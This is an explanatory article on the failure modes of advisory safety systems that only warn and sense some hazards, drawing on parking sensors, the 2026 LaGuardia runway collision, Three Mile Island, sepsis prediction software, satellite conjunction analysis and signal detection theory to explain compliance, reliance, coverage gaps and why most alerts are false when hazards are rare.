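# Failure modes of advisory systems that lack authority or full sensing of hazards

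## Advice, authority and sensing: the basic terms

An advisory safety system monitors for danger and alerts a person, who then decides what to do. Collision warnings in cars and cockpits work this way, as do drug-interaction alerts in hospital software and chatbots that answer questions about symptoms. Most also detect only some of the dangers that matter to the person they serve. This lack of authority and incomplete sensing together produce recurring failures, which accident investigators, psychologists and doctors have documented in fields that have little else in common.

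A car's parking sensors lack both authority and full sensing. Ultrasonic or radar units in the rear bumper measure the distance to whatever is behind the car, and the system beeps when that distance gets short, but it doesn't apply the brakes. In *Preventing driveway tragedies* (2014), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) described an experiment in which 111 volunteers backed a Chevrolet SUV out of a parking space, believing they were there to assess its entertainment system. The researchers put a foam cutout of a child-size crash dummy in the car's path. When the cutout stood still, every driver without an aid hit it, and parking sensors alone helped only 1 in 16 drivers avoid it. The sensors reached 8 feet back and worked only below 5 miles an hour. A car at that speed covers 8 feet in about 1.1 seconds, so the driver has only that long to hear the beep, react and stop. Some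 drivers braked at the beep, but most of them still hit the cutout.

The parking sensor system is an *advisor*, a system or person that warns or recommends but does not make the final decision. The driver is the *operator*, the person who receives the advice and decides. In other settings, the operator may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, a doctor or someone asking a chatbot a question. *Authority* is the power to make something happen or stop it. The parking sensor has none because it can only warn the driver. *Sensing coverage* is the share of relevant hazards that the advisor's inputs allow it to detect. A toddler 12 feet behind the bumper is outside the parking sensors' coverage, however well the electronics work.

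Authority and coverage vary independently. The parking sensor is low on both. A rearview camera has far better coverage but no more authority, because it only shows a picture. In 21 vehicles that IIHS measured, cameras shrank the blind zone by about 90 percent on average. Still, 56 percent of the drivers who had a camera hit the stationary cutout. A household circuit breaker has more authority but less coverage than a camera. It cuts the power without a human decision, but it responds only to excess current, and the current through a person who touches a live wire is usually far too small to trip it. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has both a view of the road and the means to stop the car.

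Drivers often misjudge the authority and coverage of their own systems. AAA (2018), the American motoring federation, reported that nearly 40 percent of surveyed drivers did not know the limits of forward collision warning or confused it with automatic emergency braking, and thought that a warning system could apply the brakes. Mistakes about coverage were more common than this mistake about authority. The Colorado Department of Transportation's summary of the research, *Drivers Rely Too Heavily on New Vehicle Safety Technologies*, reports that 80 percent of drivers did not know that blind-spot monitors cannot accurately detect bicycles, pedestrians or vehicles passing at high speed.

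### Degrees of authority

Authority is usually described on a scale. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels. At the lowest, the human does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and either waits for the human's approval or gives the human time to stop it. At the highest, the computer decides and acts alone. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the exact levels, and a coarser scale is enough for safety systems.

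| Step | What the system does | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Displays data | Notices the hazard, judges it, responds | Rearview camera |
| Warn | Signals that a hazard is present | Works out what it is and responds | Parking sensor |
| Recommend | Names a response | Accepts or rejects it | Cockpit system that directs a pilot to climb |
| Block unless overridden | Holds up an action | Gives way, or overrides the block | Prescribing software that holds an order until the doctor enters a reason |
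| Act | Carries out the response | Supervises, or intervenes afterwards | Rear automatic braking |

At the fourth step, who can lift the block matters a good deal. The operator can dismiss a *soft alert*, but a *hard stop* prevents the action unless someone else lifts it. Procedures can also give a system authority that its hardware lacks. An airliner's collision avoidance system only advises, but pilots are under strict instructions to treat every message from it as genuine and urgent (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009, *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*).

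A single scale hides differences in how automated a system is at each stage of its work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides that work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allows each stage its own level of automation. Coverage depends on the first stage and authority mostly on the last two, so a system can be strong in one and weak in the other.

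Backing crashes give a rough measure of how much a step up the scale helps. *Real-world effects of rear automatic braking and other backing assistance systems* (Cicchino, 2019) compared police-reported backing crashes among General Motors vehicles in 23 US states. Vehicles with a camera and parking sensors had 42 percent fewer such crashes than vehicles with neither. The reduction was 78 percent for vehicles that also had automatic braking, which works whether or not the driver heeds the beep. The size of the effect calls for caution because only Cadillacs offered the braking system, though the analysis adjusted for drivers' age, sex and insurance risk. IIHS's *Park assist helps drivers avoid backing crashes* (2018) reports that only 5 percent of the 640 crashes involved injuries, so the figures are a better guide to minor collisions in car parks than to crashes that injure children in driveways.

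### Errors, and two kinds of response

An advisor can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a real hazard for which it gives no alert. A *false alarm* is an alert when there is no hazard, such as when spray on the bumper sets off a parking sensor. Which error is more common depends largely on where the designer sets the alert threshold and how rare the hazard is. Unlike a false alarm, a *nuisance alert* is correct by the system's own rules but of no use to the operator, such as when a parking sensor beeps at a garage wall that the driver is carefully approaching. An *override* is the operator's decision to proceed against an alert or recommendation. It can be sensible, as it is when this driver continues towards the wall.

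Operators respond to an advisor's silence as well as to its alerts. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, suggested distinguishing the two responses in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). *Compliance* is acting when the advisor gives an alert, as when a driver stops at the beep. *Reliance* is taking the advisor's silence as a sign that all is well, as when a driver reverses without looking round because there has been no beep. In the AAA survey, about a quarter of the drivers who used blind-spot or rear cross-traffic alerts said they felt comfortable relying on them without a visual check.

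Alberdi and colleagues add that inaction counts as reliance only if the operator takes no action because the system is silent. They also say that undue compliance leads to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong alert, and that undue reliance leads to errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing about a real hazard because no alert came. Both are forms of what psychologists call *automation bias*, which means following automated advice, or trusting its silence, instead of checking other available evidence.

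Compliance and reliance can be measured from people's decisions, without asking how they feel about the aid. In an experiment in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), students judged from the length of a bar whether a factory product was faulty, first alone and then with a red or green cue from an imperfect aid. Faulty products tended to have longer bars, so each student had a cut-off length above which to reject. If a student's cut-off is 10 centimetres when working alone, and a red cue lowers it to 9 while a green cue raises it to 12, compliance is 10 − 9 = 1 and reliance is 12 − 10 = 2. (The actual measure is in standard deviations.) Their sum is the gap between the red and green cut-offs, which measures how much weight the student gives the aid overall. For a similar task, Douer and Meyer (2019) calculated in *Theoretical,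 Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that students with poor discrimination and an accurate aid should have had a gap of 3.9 standard deviations. Their average gap was 2.0, so they gave the aid about half the weight they should have.

Recent work on AI uses "reliance" more broadly. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who use language models to find health information, follows an older convention in which trust is an attitude and reliance is any behaviour that depends on the system. Meyer's narrower sense suits warning systems better, because it separates how people respond to an alert from how they act when there is none.

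### From hazard to averted harm

An advisor with no authority prevents harm only if several things happen in order. For a hazard that the operator would not otherwise have handled, the chance that the advice averts the harm is

P(averted) = s × d × h × t

where

- s is sensing coverage, the chance that the hazard is of a kind the advisor's inputs can reveal;
- d is the chance of an alert, given a hazard that the advisor can sense;
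- h is the chance that the operator heeds the alert;
- t is the chance that the response is right and in time, given that the operator heeds the alert.

More than half the harm can get through even when none of the four rates seems alarming. If s = 0.8, d = 0.9, h = 0.7 and t = 0.9, their product is 0.4536. Out of 100 hazards, 80 are within the advisor's coverage and 72 produce an alert. The operator heeds about 50 of those alerts and responds correctly and in time to about 45. Of the 55 or so failures, 28 are misses, 20 from limited coverage and 8 because the detector did not respond to something within its range. The operator disregards an alert in about 22 cases, and in the other 5 heeds it but responds wrongly or too late.

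Because the factors multiply, the total cannot exceed the smallest one. With coverage at 0.8, no improvement in alarms, training or reaction time can take the result above 0.8. Perfecting the smallest factor would also raise the total most. Perfect detection would raise it from 0.45 to 0.50, perfect coverage to 0.57 and perfect heeding to 0.65. A system with the authority to act achieves the gain from perfect heeding by removing h from the product, provided that it responds as well as the operator would have. In the IIHS experiment, the smallest factor for the parking sensors seems to have been t, since braking at the beep so seldom helped.

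In practice, changing one factor alters the others through the operator's behaviour, although the arithmetic treats the factors as independent. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it.

Detection and heeding are the clearest pair. A designer who lowers the alert threshold might raise d from 0.9 to 0.99 but cause more false alarms. If those make the operator heed fewer alerts and h drops from 0.7 to 0.6, the product falls to 0.43, and the new alarm prevents less harm than the old one. The same is true for any h below about 0.64. Alerting earlier can also reduce heeding. It leaves more time to respond, but also more time for the danger to go away by itself. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* notes that the alert then becomes a false alarm and lowers compliance with the next one. Operators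 can even reduce d to zero by switching the alarm off. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* recounts the deaths of three fishermen off Scotland in April 2016, when their boat flooded. Its flooding alarm had woken the crew so often for no reason that they had switched it off.

The evidence is less settled on how strongly false alarms affect whether people heed warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings prone to false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed.

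False alarms can also affect what operators do when no alert is sounding. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a drifting target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had an aid that announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. Another had an aid that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Misses had roughly the predicted effect, but false alarms reduced both. Students in the false-alarm group steered worse even while the aid was silent, apparently because they were checking the gauge themselves. They were also worse than students with no aid at telling failures from normal readings. Each group had only eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain,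 though earlier experiments had found effects in the same direction.

The formula applies only to hazards the operator would not otherwise have handled. Reliance on the advisor can increase the number of these hazards, though it does not appear in the product. Suppose an unaided driver handles 900 of 1,000 hazards. An advisor with the figures above averts 45 of the remaining 100, and 55 end in harm. If the driver comes to rely on the advisor, looks round less often and handles only 800 unprompted, the advisor averts 91 of the remaining 200, about twice as many as before. But 109 then end in harm, compared with 100 without an advisor. The advisor reduces total harm only if the driver still handles more than about 817 hazards unprompted.

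IIHS found a hint of this in its test with a foam cutout. Among drivers who had both a camera and parking sensors, 75 percent hit the cutout, compared with 56 percent of those who had only the camera. The researchers suggested that the sensors gave drivers a false sense of security, so they paid less attention to the screen. Drivers with both aids did look at the screen slightly less, but the difference was not statistically significant, and in Cicchino's crash records the combination was associated with a larger reduction in crashes than either aid alone.

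## Hazards the advisor cannot sense, and what its silence means

Relying on an advisor's silence is safe only to the extent that the advisor's coverage is complete. Coverage can fail in at least four ways: the hazard may not carry the device the system reads, the system may measure a proxy instead of the hazard itself, it may detect the hazard only through the operator's own actions, or poor data may lower the risk it computes.

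### Vehicles the tower's alarm could not track

At about 11.30 pm on 22 March 2026, the crew of an airliner at New York's LaGuardia Airport declared an emergency after two aborted take-offs and a smell of fumes or smoke in the cabin. Six fire and rescue vehicles and a police vehicle set out on a route that crossed runway 4, where an Air Canada Express jet with 76 people aboard was about to land. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the next few minutes in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

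The control tower had an alarm for this situation, called Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X). It combines radar with signals from transponders, radio units that broadcast a vehicle's identity and position. It shows the traffic on a screen and alerts controllers when it predicts a collision, but it cannot stop a truck or an aircraft.

None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so ASDE-X relied on radar. Because the vehicles were waiting close together, their radar targets kept merging and separating, and the system could not form a reliable track for any of them. The screen showed two targets instead of seven. Without a track for the leading fire truck, Truck 1, the system had nothing to compare with the jet's track, and it gave no alert. According to AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026), neither target crossed onto the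 runway in the replay of the display.

| Time | Truck 1 and the tower | The jet |
|---|---|---|
| 23:36:51 | Red runway entrance lights come on; Truck 1 is stationary, 460 feet from the runway | 1.2 nautical miles from the crossing |
| 23:37:04 | Controller clears Truck 1 and the vehicles with it to cross | 4,400 feet from the crossing |
| 23:37:07 | Truck 1's crew repeats the clearance and sets off | 3,700 feet from the crossing |
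| 23:37:12 | Controller instructs another aircraft, then tells Truck 1 to stop | 2,550 feet from the crossing |
| 23:37:17 | Truck 1 has passed the line where vehicles wait, at 24 mph | Main wheels touch down, 1,450 feet from the crossing |
| 23:37:20 | Controller again tells Truck 1 to stop; it is about 100 feet from the runway | Braking begins |
| 23:37:22 | Truck 1 enters the runway at 30 mph; the red lights went out a second earlier | 400 feet from the crossing |
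| About 23:37:24 | Collision | Last recorded speed 104 mph |

Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The controller had been speaking on two radio frequencies because the only colleague in the tower was coordinating the response to the first emergency. The crew member beside Truck 1's driver heard "stop stop stop" but did not at first know the order was for them.

ASDE-X had a track for the aircraft but not for Truck 1. It also runs the red entrance lights, which come on at every equipped crossing when an aircraft approaches and so need only the aircraft's track. They had been lit for about 30 seconds when Truck 1 reached the runway. The tower alarm needed both tracks. The lights therefore correctly warned a driver who had clearance to cross, but the controller who could withdraw that clearance received no alert. Truck 1 also had a tablet that could alert the crew when they approached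 a runway but could not detect an impending collision.

The lights also had a gap, because the system turns them off two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches each crossing. They therefore went dark at about the moment Truck 1 reached the edge of the runway, and anyone who looked for them only then would have seen no warning.

A transponder might not have prevented the crash. The truck set off at 23:37:07, and by AIN's timings the controller first told it to stop about eight seconds later. An alert in that interval could have led the controller to give the order a few seconds earlier, before the truck reached the waiting line, but the crew would still have had to recognise that the order was meant for them. Rick Castaldo, a retired engineer who helped install earlier versions of the system, told CBS News that it was hard to say whether a transponder would have helped (*Deadly LaGuardia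 Airport crash investigation prompts Port Authority to install transponders*). The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. *LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision*, a later CBS News report, cites a government source who confirmed that two controllers had gone home early that night.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had advised airports for 15 years to fit their vehicles with transponders, which cost less than $10,000 each, as McGeehan (2026) reported in *Port Authority to Install Tracker Not Used During Deadly LaGuardia Crash*. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs LaGuardia, had chosen a different tracking system because it followed vehicles everywhere on the airfield, including areas away from runways and taxiways. That system may have suited its drivers better, but it did not give the tower's alarm the signal it needed. The FAA's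 advice was not binding. Its May 2025 notice to airports, *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters*, is labeled "Advisory" and "Non-Directive".

Five weeks after the collision, the Port Authority announced it would install transponders at LaGuardia, Kennedy and Newark. In May, the FAA (2026) committed $16.5 million to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles, or about $8,700 each. It said more than 50 airports were interested in doing the same. LaGuardia is also due to receive a new surface radar. According to NBC Palm Springs' *New Radar Technology Coming to Airports Nationwide* (2026), it is unclear whether the radar would have prevented the crash.

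### A lamp that showed the command

The system at LaGuardia lacked data about the hazard. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had an indicator for the valve that failed, but it did not measure whether the valve was open. On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the plant's second reactor, and a relief valve opened, as it should have. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open and coolant escaped through it.

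A lamp in the control room at Three Mile Island came on when a valve's electrical control had power and went out when the power stopped. When it went out during the 1979 accident, the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The President's Commission found that the lamp showed only that a signal had gone to the valve. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the reactor's coolant escaped, though the operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve.

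The lamp showed the command sent to the valve, which served as what engineers call a *proxy* for the valve's actual position. The command and the position differ only when the valve fails, so years of normal operation would give nobody reason to doubt the lamp. It could always reveal a missing command, but it could not reveal a stuck valve.

Yet the plant had installed the lamp because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, as the President's Commission also found. An incident summary from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls the command signal an inadequate proxy. The lamp may have left the operators worse off than no lamp would have, because without one they would have had to look for other evidence.

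### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

Some advisors detect a hazard mainly through what the operator has already done about it. One example is the software hospitals use to spot early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The software computes a risk score from the patient's electronic record, which contains what staff have measured, ordered and given. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood tests and perhaps antibiotics, these entries can raise the score and trigger an alert about a condition the doctor already suspects.

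Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how the accuracy of a widely used sepsis model depended on when its scores were recorded. The model comes from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, and the study covered about 77,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They measured accuracy as the chance that a patient who develops sepsis receives a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, and 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had shown signs of recognising sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture or giving antibiotics.

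That last test is severe because doctors probably recognise the most obvious cases first, leaving a disproportionate share of patients who are hard to diagnose. Those are also the patients for whom an alert would be most useful. If a doctor has overlooked sepsis and ordered no tests, the model has little data, and a low score partly reflects the doctor's own lack of suspicion. A doctor who takes that score as a second opinion is counting the same judgement twice. A chatbot that assesses symptoms has a similar gap, because it cannot take account of a symptom that the user leaves out.

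These figures describe an old version of one product. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was reducing the model's dependence on antibiotic orders and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. COMPOSER, a newer model from another group, has had better results in use. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and patient survival* (Boussina and colleagues, 2024) compared sepsis patients before and after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced it. Deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17 percent. Other changes over the same period could have contributed, and the death rate does not measure how many alerts came before a doctor suspected sepsis.

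### Poor data and a low computed risk

A sepsis score stays low by default when tests are missing. In satellite collision warnings, poor data can actively lower the computed risk. When two objects are due to pass close to each other in orbit, software computes the probability of a collision from their estimated positions and the uncertainty in those estimates. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) examines what engineers call *probability dilution*, in which tracking data worse than a certain point make the computed probability smaller, even when the best estimate is a direct hit.

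Suppose that two satellites collide if their centres come within R = 10 metres of each other, and that the tracking data point to a direct hit. Suppose too that the error in their relative position has the same standard deviation, σ, in both directions across the line of approach. The computed probability of collision is then

P(collision) = 1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²)

The last column of the table assumes that the operator gets an alert when the computed probability reaches 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for considering an avoidance manoeuvre.

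| Tracking error (σ) | Computed probability if the estimate is a direct hit | Share of real collisions that produce an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 metres | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1,000 metres | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 | None |

The estimate is the same in every row, and only the quality of the tracking changes. With an error of 1,000 metres, the two satellites could be almost anywhere within a region several kilometres across, and only a tiny fraction of their possible positions would produce a collision. An estimated direct hit also gives the highest collision probability for any given error, so once σ exceeds about 707 metres, no estimate can reach the threshold. The system will miss every collision between such satellites, however reliably the software runs.

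The figure of 1 in 20,000 is correctly calculated. If every relative position was equally likely beforehand, about one in 20,000 passes with that reading would end in a collision, and an operator with little fuel has good reason not to manoeuvre for each of them. But a well-tracked pass with σ at 100 metres and an estimated miss of 303 metres also gives about 1 in 20,000. The two figures are equally good as forecasts, but the better tracking would have produced an alert for 98 percent of real collisions and the poorer tracking for none.

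Balch and colleagues regard this as a serious and persistent underestimate of the risk. They recommend manoeuvring when the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap, which limits the chance of missing a real collision to a level the operator chooses. This means more manoeuvres when tracking is poor, because larger regions overlap more often. The choice depends on whether the operator wants the best forecast for this pass or a limit on how many real collisions go without a warning.

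### What silence is worth

How much silence should reassure an operator depends on how often the advisor is silent when a hazard is present, compared with when there is none. Let p be the *base rate*, which is how often the hazard occurs among the situations the advisor examines, and let f be the chance of an alert when there is no hazard. As before, s is coverage and d is the chance of an alert for a hazard within coverage. If a hazard outside coverage produces an alert only by accident, as often as a safe situation does, the chance of silence when there is a hazard is

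m = s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − f)

and the risk that remains after silence is

P(hazard given silence) = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If the base rate of hazards is 1 percent, 100,000 situations include 1,000 hazards and 99,000 safe cases. An advisor with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent is silent in 94,050 of the safe cases.

| Coverage | Hazards that pass in silence | Risk before silence | Risk after silence |
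|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1% | 0.11% |
| 80% | 270 | 1% | 0.29% |
| None | 950 | 1% | 1% |

At full coverage, the risk when the advisor is silent is about a ninth of the original risk. At 80 percent coverage, the risk during silence is nearly three times as high as at full coverage. Of the 270 hazards that pass in silence, 80 are within coverage and 190 are outside it, so a better detector would help only a little. Perfect detection within coverage would still leave a risk of 0.20 percent, whereas full coverage with the original detector leaves 0.11 percent.

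The average figure can mislead an operator who is worried about one particular hazard. The bottom row applies to any hazard that the advisor cannot sense, even if it covers other hazards very well. The advisor is equally likely to be silent whether or not that hazard is present, so its silence is no evidence either way. Likewise, the dark lamp at Three Mile Island was no evidence of whether the valve was stuck. Suppose the hazard is a truck that the system cannot track, and the base rate is 1 percent. A controller who takes silence to mean a risk of 0.11 percent underestimates the risk by a factor of about nine.

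Operators seldom know which row they are in, because silence looks the same in all of them, and they learn the difference only slowly from experience. After 1,000 silent cases, an operator would on average have met about one hazard at full coverage and about three at 80 percent, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Many hazards also pass without harm, so the operator may never learn of them. A long run of uneventful silences can also lead people to check less for themselves.

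Coverage can also change from one hour to the next. LaGuardia's radar could probably have followed a single fire truck on an empty taxiway more easily than seven vehicles bunched together, and vehicles bunch together in emergencies. A controller's good experience with the system on ordinary nights would then be a poor guide to how it performs in an emergency. Some systems are also designed to stay silent in certain conditions. An airliner's collision avoidance system, for example, withholds its commands near the ground, as it did before the 2025 collision near Washington.

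### Showing the limits of coverage

A display can give the operator some of this information. The FAA reports that on the screens of ASDE-X and similar systems, a vehicle without a transponder appears as a blue diamond with no identity. The symbol at least shows that something is there and that the system has little information about it. At LaGuardia, however, two symbols stood for seven vehicles, and a busy controller would have had to compare the screen with the radio traffic or the view from the window to notice the mismatch.

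Experimental evidence suggests that information about an aid's reliability helps most when it applies to the case at hand. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with an imperfect aid that diagnosed where the ice was forming. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others also saw a continually updated indication of its confidence, and they had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This aid could at least estimate its own uncertainty. An operator who knows only an advisor's overall reliability or average coverage cannot tell whether its silence means that there is no hazard or that it cannot sense one.

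COMPOSER, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar et al., 2021), applies the same idea to sepsis by labeling a case indeterminate when the patient's data differ too much from the training data. This distinguishes a low score from the lack of a usable one, which an ordinary risk display does not do. ASDE-X could in principle do something similar, since the software had already classified its tracks near the runway as unreliable. Designers would have to decide how often to show such a notice, because one that appeared whenever two vehicles parked together would soon become a nuisance alert.

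Other gaps leave the system with nothing to display. The lamp at Three Mile Island could not show that the valve's position differed from the command, because the valve had no position sensor. The FAA is installing a cheaper surveillance system, the Surface Awareness Initiative, at 220 airports that lack ASDE-X or its equivalent. It had installed the 100th by September 2026, according to *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control*. Controllers at those airports will have a screen showing aircraft and vehicles, but only those that carry transmitters. A fire truck without one does not appear even as a blue diamond, so the taxiway it is on looks empty.

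## Why most alerts are false when hazards are rare

An accurate advisor can still give mostly false alarms when hazards are rare. Safe situations then vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so wrongly flagging a small fraction of the safe ones can produce more alerts than correctly flagging most of the dangerous ones. Better detectors and thresholds help, but each has limits.

### Overlapping evidence and a threshold

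*Signal detection theory*, which dates from the 1940s, describes how any detector, human or machine, makes errors. It treats the evidence as a single number that tends to be higher when the hazard is present. Errors occur because the range of values with the hazard overlaps the range without it. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease associated with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

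Someone has to choose a threshold, such as 30, and treat every reading at or above it as a sign of disease. Diseased eyes with readings below 30 are then misses, and healthy eyes with readings of 30 or more are false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 20 would reduce the misses but increase the false alarms. Reducing both requires better evidence, with less overlap between diseased and healthy eyes.

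The theory therefore measures the quality of the evidence separately from the threshold. A common measure of that quality is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, assuming both follow bell curves of equal width. At a d′ of 1, the curves overlap heavily. A detector that catches 95 percent of hazards and gives false alarms in 2 percent of safe situations has a d′ of about 3.7.

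The strength of a reading is its *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more likely the reading is when the hazard is present than when it is absent. In the glaucoma example, the ratio is about 2 at a pressure of 30 and about ½ at a pressure of 20.

### The best threshold for a given cost

The best threshold depends on the base rate, p, and on the cost of each error. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hazard after a reading are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p). An alert risks the cost of a false alarm, and silence risks the cost of a miss. Alerting is therefore the cheaper choice when the odds of a hazard exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which means when

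likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues credit a fuller version, which also counts the benefits of correct decisions, to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. If hazards are as common as safe situations and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the advisor should alert when the likelihood ratio is at least ½. If only 1 situation in 1,000 is hazardous, the required ratio rises to about 500. It falls to about 1 if a miss is instead 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

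In that last case, the advisor should alert whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds about 1 in 1,000. An alert can be worth giving even when it is almost certainly false, so a high share of false alarms does not prove the threshold is wrong.

### The share of alerts that are real

The share of alerts that point to a real hazard is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. For an advisor with full coverage, a detection rate of d and a false-alarm rate of f, Bayes' rule gives

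PPV = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Suppose 1 in 1,000 situations is hazardous, and an advisory system has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Among 100,000 situations, 100 are hazardous and 95 of those produce an alert. The other 99,900 are safe, but 1,998 of them also produce an alert. Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are real, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 4.5 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent leaves about 200 false alarms and raises the PPV to about 32 percent, so about two-thirds of alerts are still false.

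The original detector would have a PPV of 84 percent if 1 in 10 situations were hazardous, and 0.5 percent if 1 in 10,000 were. Coverage affects the reliability of alerts much less than the reliability of silence. Reducing it from 100 to 80 percent lowers the PPV only from 4.5 to 3.7 percent, because nearly all alerts come from safe situations.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Even if a warning system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, only a small proportion of its alarms will precede a collision, because collisions are so rare among the situations it examines.

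Some hazards are so rare that a system may never give a true alert. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* (2011) describes software that looked for unusual clusters of emergency calls as a sign of contaminated drinking water. The software raised 85 alarms between January 2008 and May 2009, about five a month, all caused by ordinary variation in the calls. Health officials found this too frequent, so the developers added a further condition for an alarm. *Comparing Verbal Media for alarm Handling*, by Stanton and Baber, cites a 1991 finding that as few as 1 percent of alarms in power generation and manufacturing were genuine, although some of the rest were confirmation messages rather than false alarms.

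By contrast, alerts from hospital bed alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up, can be mostly true. In *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* (2017), 81 of 119 alarms were true, a PPV of 68 percent. But these alarms detect patients leaving their beds, which is much more common than falling. The PPV would be far lower if only alarms for actual falls counted as true.

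The bed-alarm study also gives a "false positive rate" of 31 percent, which is roughly the share of alarms that were false. A 2026 review, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, warns against confusing that share with the false-alarm rate, the share of safe situations that produce an alarm. In the worked example, the false-alarm rate is 2 percent, but over 95 percent of alerts are false. A buyer who hears only the 2 percent figure will badly underestimate how many alerts are false.

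Software that predicts which cancer patients' symptoms will worsen shows how PPV and the threshold interact. In a simulation in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (2025), nausea worsened after 9.2 percent of treatments. When the alert threshold was a predicted risk of 22.9 percent, 28.5 percent of nausea alerts were real, about three times the base rate, but the system caught only 34.5 percent of cases. Using a single threshold of 41 percent for all nine symptoms limited the total number of alerts but produced none for nausea or anxiety, the symptoms that worsened least often.

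Raising the threshold is the easy way to reduce false alarms. In the worked example, cutting them tenfold without missing more hazards would require a better detector, with a d′ of about 4.5 instead of 3.7. The table shows the effect of changing only the threshold. Its last column gives how many times worse than a false alarm a miss would have to be for each setting to be the best one.

| False-alarm rate | Hazards detected | Real and false alerts per 100,000 situations | PPV | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
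|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 99 real, 9,990 false | 1% | 8,200 |
| 2% | 95% | 95 real, 1,998 false | 4.5% | 470 |
| 0.2% | 79% | 79 real, 200 false | 28% | 22 |

### The advisor as the first of two detectors

The threshold formula applies to an advisor working alone, but an operator usually examines the evidence too. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the two as a pair of detectors with partly overlapping information. The advisor gives an alert, and the operator confirms or rejects it. Sorkin and Woods found that designers usually chose the threshold that best balanced the advisor's own detections and false alarms, and that this threshold was not the best one for the pair.

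When an operator has limited time to check alerts, a higher threshold can help them find more hazards. Suppose that a miss is 470 times as bad as a false alarm, so that the middle row of the table is best for a system that acts on its own alerts. Suppose also that an operator judges every checked alert correctly but has time to check only 500 for every 100,000 situations. The middle setting produces 2,093 alerts. The operator cannot tell in advance which are real, so checking 500 of them finds about 23 of the 95 detected hazards. A higher threshold that produces only 500 alerts detects about 85 hazards, and the operator finds them all.

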